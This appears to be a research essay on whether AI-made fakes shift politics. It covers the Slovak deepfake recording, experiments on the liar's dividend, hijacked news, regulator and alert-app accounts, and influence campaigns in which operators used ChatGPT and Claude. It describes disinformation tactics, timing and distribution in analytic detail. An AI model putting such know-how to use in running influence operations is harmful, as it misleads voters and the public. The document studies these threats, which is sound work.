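A correction does little good once people have acted on the fake. Chesney and Citron use the term "decisional chokepoints" for short periods in which people make decisions they can't take back. One of their examples is a compromising fake video of a leading prospect, released just as a professional sports draft begins. Cautious teams would pick other players, and later proof of the forgery would not undo their choices.

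Realism matters at a chokepoint, as it does with Hwang's held-back fake, because it delays the correction. Suppose the forged Port Ellery memo appears 12 hours before the polls close and gains 500 readers an hour, or 6,000 in all. If the memo is crude, the council exposes it after one hour, and the correction then reaches 500 of those readers an hour, so 500 are still misled when the polls close. If the memo is convincing and takes ten hours to expose, 5,000 are still misled. If it had appeared a week earlier and drawn the same 6,000 readers, the correction would have reached all of them in time, whether the memo was crude or convincing.

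The example depends on corrections reaching the people who saw the fake. Chesney and Citron cite a study of Facebook users in which people who read fake news almost never read a fact-check that might have debunked it. If that is typical, the timing of a fake matters less than Chesney and Citron suggest, because most readers would stay misled however early it appeared.

Chesney and Citron saw the 2017 French presidential election as a near miss. Russian operators stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some and released a large batch. The release failed because the operators were easy to trace, the material was dull, and Macron's staff had planted false documents in their own systems to confuse thieves. The release also left the campaign and the press time to explain all this. They thought a shocking fake recording, released as the polls opened, would have been worse, and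 that such attacks were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

Early voting lengthens the period in which a fake can affect votes before it is corrected, because some people vote before the campaign ends. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a Russia-linked video, probably made with AI, that accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. It appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began. Texans who voted that afternoon did not have the two weeks that election-day voters had to learn that the accusation was false.

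### Disowning real evidence

Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what guilty people gain when everyone knows that recordings can be faked. A politician caught on tape can call the tape a deepfake. That claim becomes more plausible as the public learns more about deepfakes, so campaigns that warn people about fakes could help liars. The journalist Mathew Ingram suggested in CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024), an article otherwise sceptical about deepfakes, that the liar's dividend might be the greatest risk.

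In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript. The other three experiments used only text.

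In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement dismissing the story as misinformation. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

For written reports, the false claims raised support for the politician, even among supporters of the other party. Across the experiments, the statement about uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the one blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a false claim.

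The claims failed against video in three of four tests. The exception was the statement that blamed opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after that year's elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest that partisan feeling or greater familiarity with deepfakes might explain this result. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 per cent to 8 per cent since the first experiment.

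These results only partly support the claim that AI creates a liar's dividend. The dividend appeared for text, which people have always been able to invent, but mostly not for video, where AI was supposed to make the difference. In the remaining experiment, a false claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but its advantage over a plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance. Liars may have gained about as much from a plain denial before deepfakes existed. Schiff and colleagues also found, in another experiment, that fact-checking can eliminate the gain.

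The video result helps the argument about recorded voices. If viewers trust video so much that politicians can't disown a real one, politicians may also be unable to disown a fake. Both findings may be out of date, because the last experiment took place before most people had seen a convincing AI-generated video.

### The Slovak recording

Slovakia held a parliamentary election on 30 September 2023. The main contenders were Robert Fico's party, Smer, which had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and the pro-European Progressive Slovakia, led by Michal Šimečka. Two days before the vote, a video began to circulate containing a fake conversation between Šimečka and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*. In it, they seemed to discuss rigging the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority.

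The video was two minutes and 13 seconds long and showed two low-resolution photographs over a soundtrack. The sound was so poor that the video's makers added subtitles. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traced the video's spread, and IPI's *Fake voices of Europe* gives some of the timings from that morning.

| 28 September | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
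| 10:43 (11:43 in Moscow) | RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, reports a claim by Russian intelligence that the US is using bribery and intimidation to make Progressive Slovakia win. Slovakia's 48-hour pre-election moratorium begins |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and head of the Supreme Court, forwards the video to his public Telegram channel |
| About 15:00 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on two Facebook accounts |
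| 15:45 | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start to examine it |
| About 16:00 | The police warn the public about AI-generated recordings |
| Shortly before 22:00 | AFP publishes its finding that the conversation is not authentic |

Harabin forwarded the video from a private account called "Gabika Ha", whose posts he had shared 27 times before. The video has not been traced further back, and Harabin told Kőváry Sólymos that he did not remember sharing it. His post had over 13,000 views and Marček's had about 50,000. An AFP fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000, plus another 30,000 from one Instagram post. People also passed the video on by chain email, which nobody could count. The known counts are far below the "millions" who, according to Savoia in *Slovakia’s election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*, heard this recording or another fake, in which Šimečka promised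 to raise the price of beer.

The fake drew public rebuttals despite the moratorium, which barred the media from reporting on the election and politicians from commenting publicly. Many later accounts say the moratorium left the fake unanswered, but Šimečka called it "colossal, evident" nonsense on X, as ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023) reports, and *Denník N* quickly denounced it. AFP's detailed analysis took about six hours, partly because no tool could reliably identify AI-generated audio. The fact-checker consulted outside experts and pointed to unnatural intonation.

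Nobody has established who made the video. It closely matched the Russian intelligence claim. The next evening, Harabin appeared on Russian state television and alleged American manipulation of the election. The head of the Slovak interior ministry's centre for hybrid threats saw similarities but said he could not prove a connection.

### Did it decide the election?

Smer won, and The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said a digitally altered video had "swung" the result. Much of the speculation rested on exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, offer a simpler explanation for the gap between the polls and the result, which is that Fico's distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. Exit polls would be the wrong evidence anyway, because they survey people who have already voted. If a fake released on Thursday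 had changed votes, it should also have changed what those voters told pollsters on Saturday.

The vote margin also makes it unlikely that the video changed the result. Smer finished about five percentage points ahead of Progressive Slovakia, a lead of nearly 150,000 votes. If the video's only effect was to move voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, it would have had to move about 74,000 of them to change who won. Even if every Facebook and Instagram view that AFP counted was by a different person, and none of them already opposed Šimečka, more than half of those viewers would have had to switch.

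De Nadal and Jančárik point to longer-running causes. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and over half the population believed disinformation about election manipulation. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the recording played a key role in rousing disenchanted voters, but describes its analysis as speculative.

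De Nadal and Jančárik don't dismiss the recording altogether. They note that researchers who say misinformation has little reach mostly can't see into private messaging and often study countries where people trust the news more than Slovaks do. They also warn about politicians who share a fake while claiming to believe it. Such a politician gives the fake an audience and can plead innocence when someone exposes it.

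Much of this case supports the distribution argument. A fake with poor sound reached most of its known audience after well-known politicians posted it, as the crude Pentagon picture did through verified accounts. The demand argument also fits, because the recording was about a rigged election and many people in the country already expected one. Neither explanation involves channel compromise, because Harabin and Marček willingly posted the video on their own accounts.

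The case for realism rests on the two voices, which gave Marček what sounded like a confession instead of only an unsupported allegation against a rival politician. Fact-checkers then had to show that a private conversation had not taken place. To have that effect, the recording only had to be good enough that nobody could disprove it at once. This supports the claim that a recorded voice carries authority, but it gives little reason to think that a more polished fake would have done better.

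### From forecasts to DiResta's 2026 account

Chesney and Citron predicted that a fake would tip an election. There is still no clear example, and Slovakia is a weak candidate. They also predicted that fakes would more often cast doubt on elections than decide them, which is closer to what happened in Slovakia.

Goldstein and colleagues made a longer list of forecasts. They expected more groups to run influence operations, firms for hire to gain importance, and campaigns to grow. They also expected chatbots that would try to persuade people one at a time, and messages that were more persuasive and harder to detect. In Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy revisit these forecasts in light of later operations. They note that researchers expected AI to bring more sophisticated and deceptive campaigns. Their subtitle, "How AI Slop Is Powering Influence Campaigns", refers to careless,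 mass-produced material, so quantity has evidently been easier to achieve than quality.

DiResta's emphasis has changed too. In 2024 she told CJR that the most common kind of AI-run account on X was the "reply guy", which merely echoes other people's posts. Such accounts can make an opinion look more popular than it is, even if no single reply is persuasive. By October 2026, in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, she was describing state propagandists who used AI for much more than posts. Iranian operators had used Anthropic's model Claude to help write their campaign doctrine and plan the funeral of the country's Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, had used it to produce articles.

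None of those uses depends on a realistic fake. A better campaign plan may help an operator choose targets, and faster writing may keep a website full. DiResta's article also covers agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, which could help operators run a campaign too. The article treats the gains in quantity and quality as real but leaves open whether such campaigns influence public opinion. The evidence supports this more modest claim better than it supports Chesney and Citron's.

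### What only this view predicts

Both sides expect a claim that people want to believe to spread once a popular account has posted it, so we can't learn much from cases like Slovakia about which side is right. A better test would keep the account and the message the same and change only the form. If realism itself matters, a recording should convince more people than a written allegation, and a realistic recording should convince more than an obviously artificial one. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument implies that these differences would be small.

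If realistic content changes the threat, a fake that takes experts a day to expose should do more damage on the eve of a vote than a month earlier, even with an audience of the same size. The timing should matter much less for a crude fake. Platforms should also take longer to remove networks that write fluently than networks that make mistakes, so the fluent networks should gain more authentic engagement. If investigators catch both equally fast from their behaviour, fluency has helped the operators little.

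The liar's dividend implies that as people get used to convincing AI video, false denials should start to work against video about as well as they worked against text in 2021 and 2022. The argument about distribution doesn't imply this, because a politician who disowns a real video already has an audience and doesn't need a fake. Repeating the experiments by Schiff and colleagues with today's viewers would test this prediction.

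## What happened when real channels were hijacked

An intruder who takes over a channel immediately gets its audience, and so skips the work of building one, which Kapoor and Narayanan think is what limits most influence operations. The owner usually regains control within minutes or hours, and many intruders have posted no more than a line of text before then. If takeover is the main danger, these incidents should have produced some of the largest effects on record, and the quality of the fake should have mattered little.

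### One sentence from the Associated Press

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers posted a single sentence from the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, saying that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The account had nearly 2 million followers. According to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*, the companies in the S&P 500 share index briefly lost $136.5 billion in value in a fall that lasted about three minutes. Oil prices and American government bond yields also dipped (Washington Times, 2013).

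The AP announced the hack at 1:12 p.m., and the White House press secretary said that the president was fine. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets. By then the Dow Jones index had fallen 143 points, or about 1 per cent, and regained them within five minutes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stocks surge after fake tweet scare* reports that the index closed 1 per cent up. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported President Assad, claimed responsibility.

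Many readers doubted the AP tweet at once. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a research survey, describes users asking within 60 seconds whether the news was real or the account hacked. The market fell anyway, partly because of automated trading. According to *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015), trading programs took the tweet as a signal of bad news within seconds. Human traders who saw prices falling also had a reason to sell if they expected others to, even if they didn't believe in the explosions. The case is good evidence that a trusted name can move a fast market, but much weaker evidence that a takeover persuades people.

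Hijackings of other news accounts in those years had less effect. On 4 July 2011, hijackers used the account of Fox News's politics desk to report that Obama had been assassinated, a more serious claim than the AP hoax's report that he was injured. American stock markets were closed for the holiday, so the report could not move share prices that day. In August 2014, the same paper notes, hijackers used Yahoo News's account to spread a false story about Ebola in Atlanta. Later that year the Internet Research Agency pushed its own Atlanta Ebola hoax, which Chesney and Citron thought had failed for lack of evidence. The Yahoo story came from a real newsroom's account but still caused nothing comparable to the AP crash.

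In 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread through accounts that only looked like news organisations. The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3 per cent, roughly a third of its fall after the AP's account was hijacked in 2013. This is a rough comparison between a real news account and imitations. An injured president is more alarming than smoke near an office building, and trading programs had changed in ten years, so the AP's name can't explain the whole difference.

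### The regulator's account

On 9 January 2024 an intruder gained control of the phone number linked to the X account of the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The account then announced that the SEC had approved funds that hold bitcoin and trade on stock exchanges. The US Justice Department later said that bitcoin's price rose by more than $1,000 after the post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC, denied the announcement from a personal account about 15 minutes after it appeared. The SEC approved the funds the next day.

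Investors had been expecting the SEC's decision all week, so the post was plausible, and only the SEC could confirm it. Reporters outside the White House can see whether there has been an explosion, but an SEC approval doesn't exist until the SEC issues it, and people would check the SEC's own account. For claims like this, hijacking the account gives the attacker control of both the message and the obvious way to verify it, so a more realistic fake would have added very little.

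### Three news agencies

Shortly after midnight on 24 May 2017, the state-owned Qatar News Agency published remarks in which the country's emir appeared to praise Iran and Hamas and to doubt that President Trump would stay in office for long. Qatar's government said within hours that hackers had invented them. Media in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) kept reporting the remarks as genuine. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic relations with Qatar, and Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border. The dispute lasted until January 2021.

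No other takeover described here preceded anything so serious, and this one would reach Category Six on the Breakout Scale. It is unclear how much the fake remarks contributed. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had already withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar in 2014, in an earlier round of the same dispute. In July 2017 American intelligence officials told the *Washington Post* that they believed the UAE had arranged the hack, which the UAE denied. If the officials were right, one of the governments that punished Qatar knew the remarks were false and used them as a pretext, for which they only had to be quotable.

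Two European news agencies had similar intrusions in the spring of 2024, with far less effect. On 23 April hackers posted a story on the Czech News Agency's public website, in Czech and English, about a Ukrainian plot to kill Slovakia's president-elect, Peter Pellegrini. They did not get it onto the agency's service for newsrooms. On 31 May the Polish Press Agency's own service carried a report that Poland would mobilise 200,000 people from 1 July and send them to Ukraine. The agency withdrew the report, then withdrew a second copy that appeared about 20 minutes later. Polish ministers denied the story and blamed Russia.

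The Polish hijackers had the better channel, since other outlets copy what a national news agency sends them. They also chose a claim that Polish families would care about. But the Polish government, which would have had to order the mobilisation, denied it almost immediately, and Polish readers had no strong reason to prefer the hijackers' version. Qatar's government also issued a denial, but its neighbours had their own reasons to ignore it. The demand argument explains this difference better than the distribution argument.

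### Broadcasts that gave themselves away

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers attacked the Ukrainian television news channel Ukraine 24. They used its on-screen news ticker to claim that President Zelensky had told Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The channel's website carried a deepfake video of Zelensky making the same appeal. His head didn't fit his body properly, and his voice was too deep. Zelensky recorded a reply the same day, and the large American platforms removed copies of the fake. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a video was likely.

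This case comes closer than any other real case to a direct comparison, because the hijackers put a crude text and a deepfake with the same message on the same outlet on the same day. There is no sign that either version led anyone to surrender. The video was too poorly made to show what a convincing one would have done, though Zelensky would have replied to even a flawless fake within hours.

On the night of 10 December 2023, people in the UAE watching European channels through an internet television box saw the message "We have no choice but to hack to deliver this message to you." The hackers did not pretend to be the broadcaster. An AI-generated newsreader then presented a bulletin about Palestinian women and children, with graphic pictures of their suffering. One Dubai resident, who had been watching BBC News, called it "surreal and scary", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE: Cyberattack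 disrupts TV services* (2023). Another found the same bulletin on every channel. The provider apologised but had still not fixed the problem the next day.

Microsoft later attributed the attack to Cotton Sandstorm, a hacking group run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. IranWire's *Iranian Fake News* (2024) reports that the group published videos of itself breaking into three streaming services, and that viewers in Britain and Canada also saw disruptions. Microsoft called the attack the first Iranian influence operation it had detected in which AI was a key part of the message. According to VOA's *Iranian Hackers Interrupt UAE Broadcasts With Deepfake News*, Microsoft also thought Iran's work in support of Hamas aimed as much to appear influential as to achieve concrete results. Antoniuk's *TV service in UAE hacked to show alleged atrocities in Palestine* (2023) notes that nobody knows how many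 people saw the bulletin. A reliable audience figure is unlikely because the service was unlicensed.

Hackers have also frequently hijacked Iran's own state television. In 2022 they showed leaders of an exiled opposition group on several channels for a few seconds. During the war with Israel in June 2025 they showed protest footage and calls for an uprising. According to i24NEWS, the broadcaster told viewers that any unrelated images came from Israeli interference with the satellite signal. On 18 January 2026 hijackers interrupted several channels for about ten minutes, according to ThaiCERT's *Hacktivist Group Hijacks Iranian State TV Signal to Broadcast Protest Footage* (2026). They showed Reza Pahlavi, the exiled crown prince, and urged soldiers not to fire on protesters. Six weeks later, on the second day of the American and Israeli air campaign, viewers saw speeches by Donald Trump and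 Benjamin Netanyahu for several minutes, according to Iran International's *Iran state TV satellite broadcast briefly hacked, showing Trump speech* (2026).

A hijacker who puts Pahlavi on Iranian state television reaches its viewers but doesn't gain its credibility, because everyone watching can tell that the broadcaster still opposes the monarchy. In terms of E = N × a × d, the takeover raises the number of people reached (N) but not the share who accept the message (a), which it may lower. Because the audience notices the takeover, these broadcasts don't count as channel compromise.

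Reach alone can still be valuable. In January 2026 the Iranian opposition had few other ways to address people inside the country, because the government had shut down the internet during a crackdown in which, activists said, at least 3,941 people had died. The hijackers also broadcast a claim, without evidence, that some members of the security forces had laid down their weapons and sworn allegiance to the people (Gambrell, 2026, *Hackers disrupt Iranian state TV to broadcast video of exiled crown prince*). Soldiers who believed this might find it easier to defect. Interrupting state television also embarrassed the government, whatever viewers thought of Pahlavi, and clips of the interruption spread around the world.

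### Prayer times and air-raid alerts

Phone apps have become targets as well. At 9:52 a.m. on 28 February 2026, shortly after the first explosions in Tehran, users of the prayer-time app BadeSaba received a notification saying that help had arrived. More followed over the next half hour, calling on soldiers to lay down their weapons and promising an amnesty. Nobody claimed responsibility. In *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that a government was probably behind the hack because the messages came so soon after the strikes. *Information warfare in Iran* (Olejnik, 2026) argues that the intruders must have had access to the app's systems well before the war, probably for weeks or months.

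Olejnik compares the notifications to leaflets dropped from aircraft and considers them more effective at delivering a message. The comparison is a good one, and it also suggests a limit, since people who pick up an enemy leaflet don't think their own government wrote it. BadeSaba's users relied on the app for prayer times, which gave them no particular reason to trust it about amnesties. The size of the audience is uncertain. Schneier quotes a report of more than 5 million downloads from Google's app store, while Olejnik gives 37 million installations. These figures don't show how many phones displayed the messages, and neither account describes a soldier who defected because of them.

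On 20 June 2026, phones in several Brazilian states, including São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, displayed an "extreme alert" from the civil defence authority. The alert consisted of one misspelt word for misanthropy, so the intruder used one of the country's most urgent channels without making a claim or giving an instruction. SC Media's *Brazil’s emergency alert system investigated after ‘extreme’ fake alert sent* (2026) reports that the authorities confirmed the alert was false and began an investigation.

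The takeover of Ukraine's Air Alert app that autumn was a much better test, because the false messages imitated what the app normally does. As of January 2026, 6.6 million active users relied on Air Alert for warnings of Russian missiles and drones. Just before 11 p.m. on 1 November, the app began warning people in Kyiv of radiation and a chemical threat, then of a Russian Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear warheads, and then of street fighting. Antoniuk (2026) reports from Kyiv in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* that the alerts looked genuine and used the app's familiar voice.

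Kyiv did not panic. The air force quickly said on Telegram that the enemy had probably compromised the app, and the sirens and a separate city app kept working normally. The hijackers also made mistakes. They wrote in Russian, though Ukrainian law requires official messages to be in Ukrainian, and one alert linked to the Telegram channel of an unknown hacking group. Two residents told Reuters they realized almost at once what was happening. The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine, Russia emergency apps hacked to send out false nuclear alerts* quotes one of them, a businessman whose family and friends had not panicked either, as saying the alerts "didn't trigger the kind of reaction in society that they expected". This evidence comes from only a few interviews, but a mass panic in Kyiv would have been hard to miss.

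About three hours later, users of the app run by Russia's emergencies ministry received warnings that nuclear warheads were on their way. The messages contained swearing and advised people to shelter in basements. They named the delivery system as the P1-SUN, which is a small Ukrainian drone for shooting down other drones, according to The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026). A group of hackers in Kyiv claimed responsibility.

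A false alarm can also do harm after it has failed, because people may ignore the next real one. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation thought this was the purpose of the attack on Air Alert, according to Чиренко (2026), in *В ЦПД пояснили, навіщо хакери зламали додаток "Повітряна тривога"*. The developers restored the main services within two hours, but rumours spread that the hackers had obtained users' locations. According to *Розробники "Повітряної тривоги" дали розлогий коментар про злам застосунка* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, the developers denied this, called related claims about viruses a deliberate attempt to make people delete the app, and asked those who had deleted it to reinstall it. Nobody has published a count of how many people deleted the app or began to ignore its warnings, which would be a better measure of the damage than the number of people who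 were frightened for ten minutes.

### Crude text compared with AI-made content

| Takeover | Form of the message | Did it pose as the channel's own? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 2013 | One sentence | Yes | Share prices fell about 1 per cent for a few minutes |
| Qatar News Agency, 2017 | Invented quotations | Yes | Four states cut ties 12 days later, with older motives |
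| Ukraine 24, 2022 | On-screen text and a deepfake | Yes | None known |
| Streaming services in the UAE, 2023 | AI newsreader | No | Distressed viewers, number unknown |
| SEC, 2024 | Short announcement | Yes | Bitcoin rose by over $1,000, then fell by over $2,000 |
| Polish Press Agency, 2024 | Two copies of a news report | Yes | Official denials |
| BadeSaba, 2026 | Text notifications | No | None known |
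| Air Alert, 2026 | Alerts in the app's format | Mostly | Brief alarm, and some users deleted the app |

Plain text produced all the large effects, and neither of the cases with AI-made content had a measurable one. But text also failed several times, and the AI cases had other handicaps. To believe the Zelensky video, people had to accept that a president who had refused to leave Kyiv now wanted to surrender. The UAE bulletin opened by announcing the hack, so it could hardly benefit from the broadcaster's credibility, however lifelike its newsreader was. The viewers who spoke to Khaleej Times were upset largely by the pictures, which a human presenter or captions could have introduced just as well. The AI newsreader probably saved the hackers from having to put a person on camera.

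Crude text works on a hijacked channel because the channel makes it look real. An intruder on the AP's account doesn't have to forge the AP's name or logo, and the false alerts in Kyiv came in the app's own voice. But this applies only where the audience expects text, and television viewers expect a presenter. If hijackers replaced the regular newsreader with a good clone in the usual studio, viewers might not notice the takeover, and a caption could not achieve that. None of these cases combined a convincing clone with a broadcaster's own identity. The Ukraine 24 hijackers tried something similar with the tools of early 2022, which were much worse than today's. The takeovers are therefore good evidence that realism adds little to a hijacked news account or alert app, but almost no evidence that the same is true of television.

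### Time to act and time to correct

The hijackings that moved markets left less time for a correction before people acted than most of the others did. Trading programs acted on the AP's tweet within seconds, and the AP took five minutes to correct it. A soldier deciding whether to desert, or a voter three weeks before an election, will usually hear the correction before acting.

A takeover is also easier to correct than an ordinary fake, because the owner can post the correction on the recovered channel. People who see a false story in their feed rarely see the fact-check, but followers of a hijacked page are likely to see the page's apology. In the earlier calculation, a forged memo on the *Port Ellery Gazette*'s hijacked page reached 60,000 people, convinced 15 per cent of them and was worth 900 votes. If the hijacking came three weeks before the vote, the editor regained the page that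 evening, and the correction convinced nine in ten of those who had believed the memo, the operators would be left with 90 votes. If they instead used the page an hour before the polls closed to falsely report a gas leak at the polling station, and 400 people who were about to vote for the lease stayed at home, a correction that evening would come too late to recover those votes.

Owners don't always react quickly. When hijackers took over Skype's Twitter account on New Year's Day 2014, the company took more than two hours to remove their message, presumably because of the holiday, according to *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks*. An intruder who can choose when to act, as BadeSaba's apparently could, might choose a time when the owner is likely to respond slowly.

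### Followers without an audience

The account with 17,000 followers that OpenAI described in 2025 was called Focus Lens News. Its operators presented it as an independent European news outlet and used ChatGPT to write its posts. OpenAI suspected that it was an old account someone had stolen. If so, this was a takeover with AI-written content and an existing following, and judging by the AP case, it should have done quite well.

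OpenAI found no significant authentic engagement with any of the social media accounts in the Focus Lens News network, and put the operation's public side at the low end of Category Two. The AP's followers in 2013 had chosen to get news from the AP, and trading programs monitored its account for that news too. The operators of Focus Lens News had acquired an old account's followers, but not a reputation that would have made those followers pay attention.

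The operators may not have minded. OpenAI thinks their main aim was to collect intelligence by posing as professionals, and they sent messages to researchers and journalists who might have useful information. Having 17,000 followers makes a stranger look more like a real journalist, even if none of those followers read the posts. Counting such accounts as captured audiences would greatly exaggerate how often operators gain a trusted channel.

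### How much these cases can prove

The AP and SEC cases stand out partly because market prices are recorded every second. Nobody surveyed Poles about the false mobilisation report or Iranians about Pahlavi's ten minutes on television, so a modest change in opinion could have gone unnoticed. Eady and colleagues did look for an effect from Russian posts on Twitter, so not finding one is stronger evidence of no effect than the lack of a measured effect in Poland or Iran.

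The record is also biased towards spectacular cases. Hijackers who show an enemy leader on state television want attention, and some publish the proof themselves, as Cotton Sandstorm did. News outlets on one side of a conflict also have reasons to report the other side's embarrassments. Geo News' *Indian news channels 'hacked' during president's address* (2026) reported that hackers had put Pakistan's national anthem on two Indian channels. Geo News is a Pakistani outlet, and it attributed the story to unnamed reports. An intruder who changed one figure in a news agency's story and left no other trace might never appear in the record. Such small changes could last much longer than a false nuclear alert, and there is no good way to estimate how common they are.

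Even with those gaps, the narrow claim that takeover is the main danger looks too strong. Takeovers have moved markets for a few minutes without AI, and one gave governments an excuse for a diplomatic break they may have wanted anyway. They are a serious threat wherever people or programs act on a single announcement, as in financial markets, emergency alerts and the last hours of an election. But none has demonstrably changed what a large public believes about politics. Most influence operations never try a takeover, and those that do rarely keep the channel for more than a day. An operator who wants to use a trusted outlet for months needs somebody's consent, gained by deceiving an editor, paying an influencer or buying the outlet.

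## How far AI-written material travelled through different channels

If channels matter more than content, AI-written material should travel much further through editors and influencers who accept it than through fake accounts. This used to be hard to test because outsiders could rarely tell which texts a model had written. Companies that run the models can compare the text an operator generated with what later appeared online, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish many of these matches.

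### Six tweets from one prompt

In February 2026, OpenAI described a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI called the operation Fish Food. Its main user wrote prompts in Russian asking for batches of comments in English. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account with no declared connection to Rybar.

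| | Most-seen tweet | Least-seen tweet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 | About 2,600 |
| Followers of the account | Over 600,000 | 827 | About 730 |
| Views per follower | 0.25 | 0.07 | About 3.6 |

The ratio of views is the product of the other two ratios. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in followers accounts for about five-sixths of the difference in views. The remaining factor of 3.6 could come from the wording, the timing or how active the followers were. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets.

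The comparison is unusually good for this field because the model, the prompt and the general message were the same, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The six tweets had different wording and weren't randomly assigned to accounts, so the operators may have given the best one to the most popular account. OpenAI recorded the follower counts on 26 January 2026, and they may have been different when the tweets were posted. Views can also come from people who don't follow an account, and one share by a celebrity could add thousands. A proper test would have each account post every tweet, in random order.

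AI wrote all six tweets, so the comparison can't show whether a human writer would have done better. It also doesn't cover realistic video or cloned voices. It does support the narrower point that a text convincing enough for X may reach 57 people or 150,000, depending largely on who posts it.

OpenAI also could not confirm how the tweets got from ChatGPT to the six accounts, so the account with 600,000 followers might belong to the operators, be rented out, or belong to a sympathiser who likes ready-made text. The same ChatGPT user translated a list of services that Rybar could offer to clients, including a network of amplifiers and paid articles in French-language media. The most ambitious project, in Africa, had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the sales pitches, but the list fits the Indian interviewees' description of distribution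 as something a well-funded operator can buy.

### Fake people and invented newsrooms

Operators without a popular account have mostly done badly, even when many people already agreed with their message. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that wrote posts criticising American data centres in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. Fake accounts then shared short comments, cartoons and rumours of an OpenAI data leak that never happened. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI put the campaign in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI gave the same rating to a related campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", which stayed on one platform. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful breakout from Chinese activity of this kind.

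Many Americans disliked data centres without Chinese influence. According to the demand argument, a fake from an unknown account can spread if an audience already wants its message. That audience existed here, but the posts barely spread. Simon and Altay could reply that real critics had already given the audience all the criticism it had time for. That is probably part of the explanation, but it means that a popular message isn't enough for an operator competing with sincere people who say the same thing.

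A large staff didn't guarantee an audience either. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user described a wider effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI searched for the campaign's hashtag and found memes on several platforms. The most popular one it found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four. The user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

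Some of this user's other work didn't need a large audience. The status reports described posting fake obituaries and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and filing thousands of complaints against another critic's X account to get it restricted. If the aim is to frighten or silence one person, a low Breakout rating is a poor measure of the harm.

An operator can also create its own news outlets. Anthropic found a network of about 70 sites posing as news outlets, with fake journalists, that published 8,913 articles. More than 250 fake accounts commented on them. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another, with the tone adjusted for readers in different regions. Publishing on this scale used to require a large staff, and AI has largely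 removed that need. But a new site starts with no readers, however many articles it publishes, and this network's early followers on X included its own fake personas.

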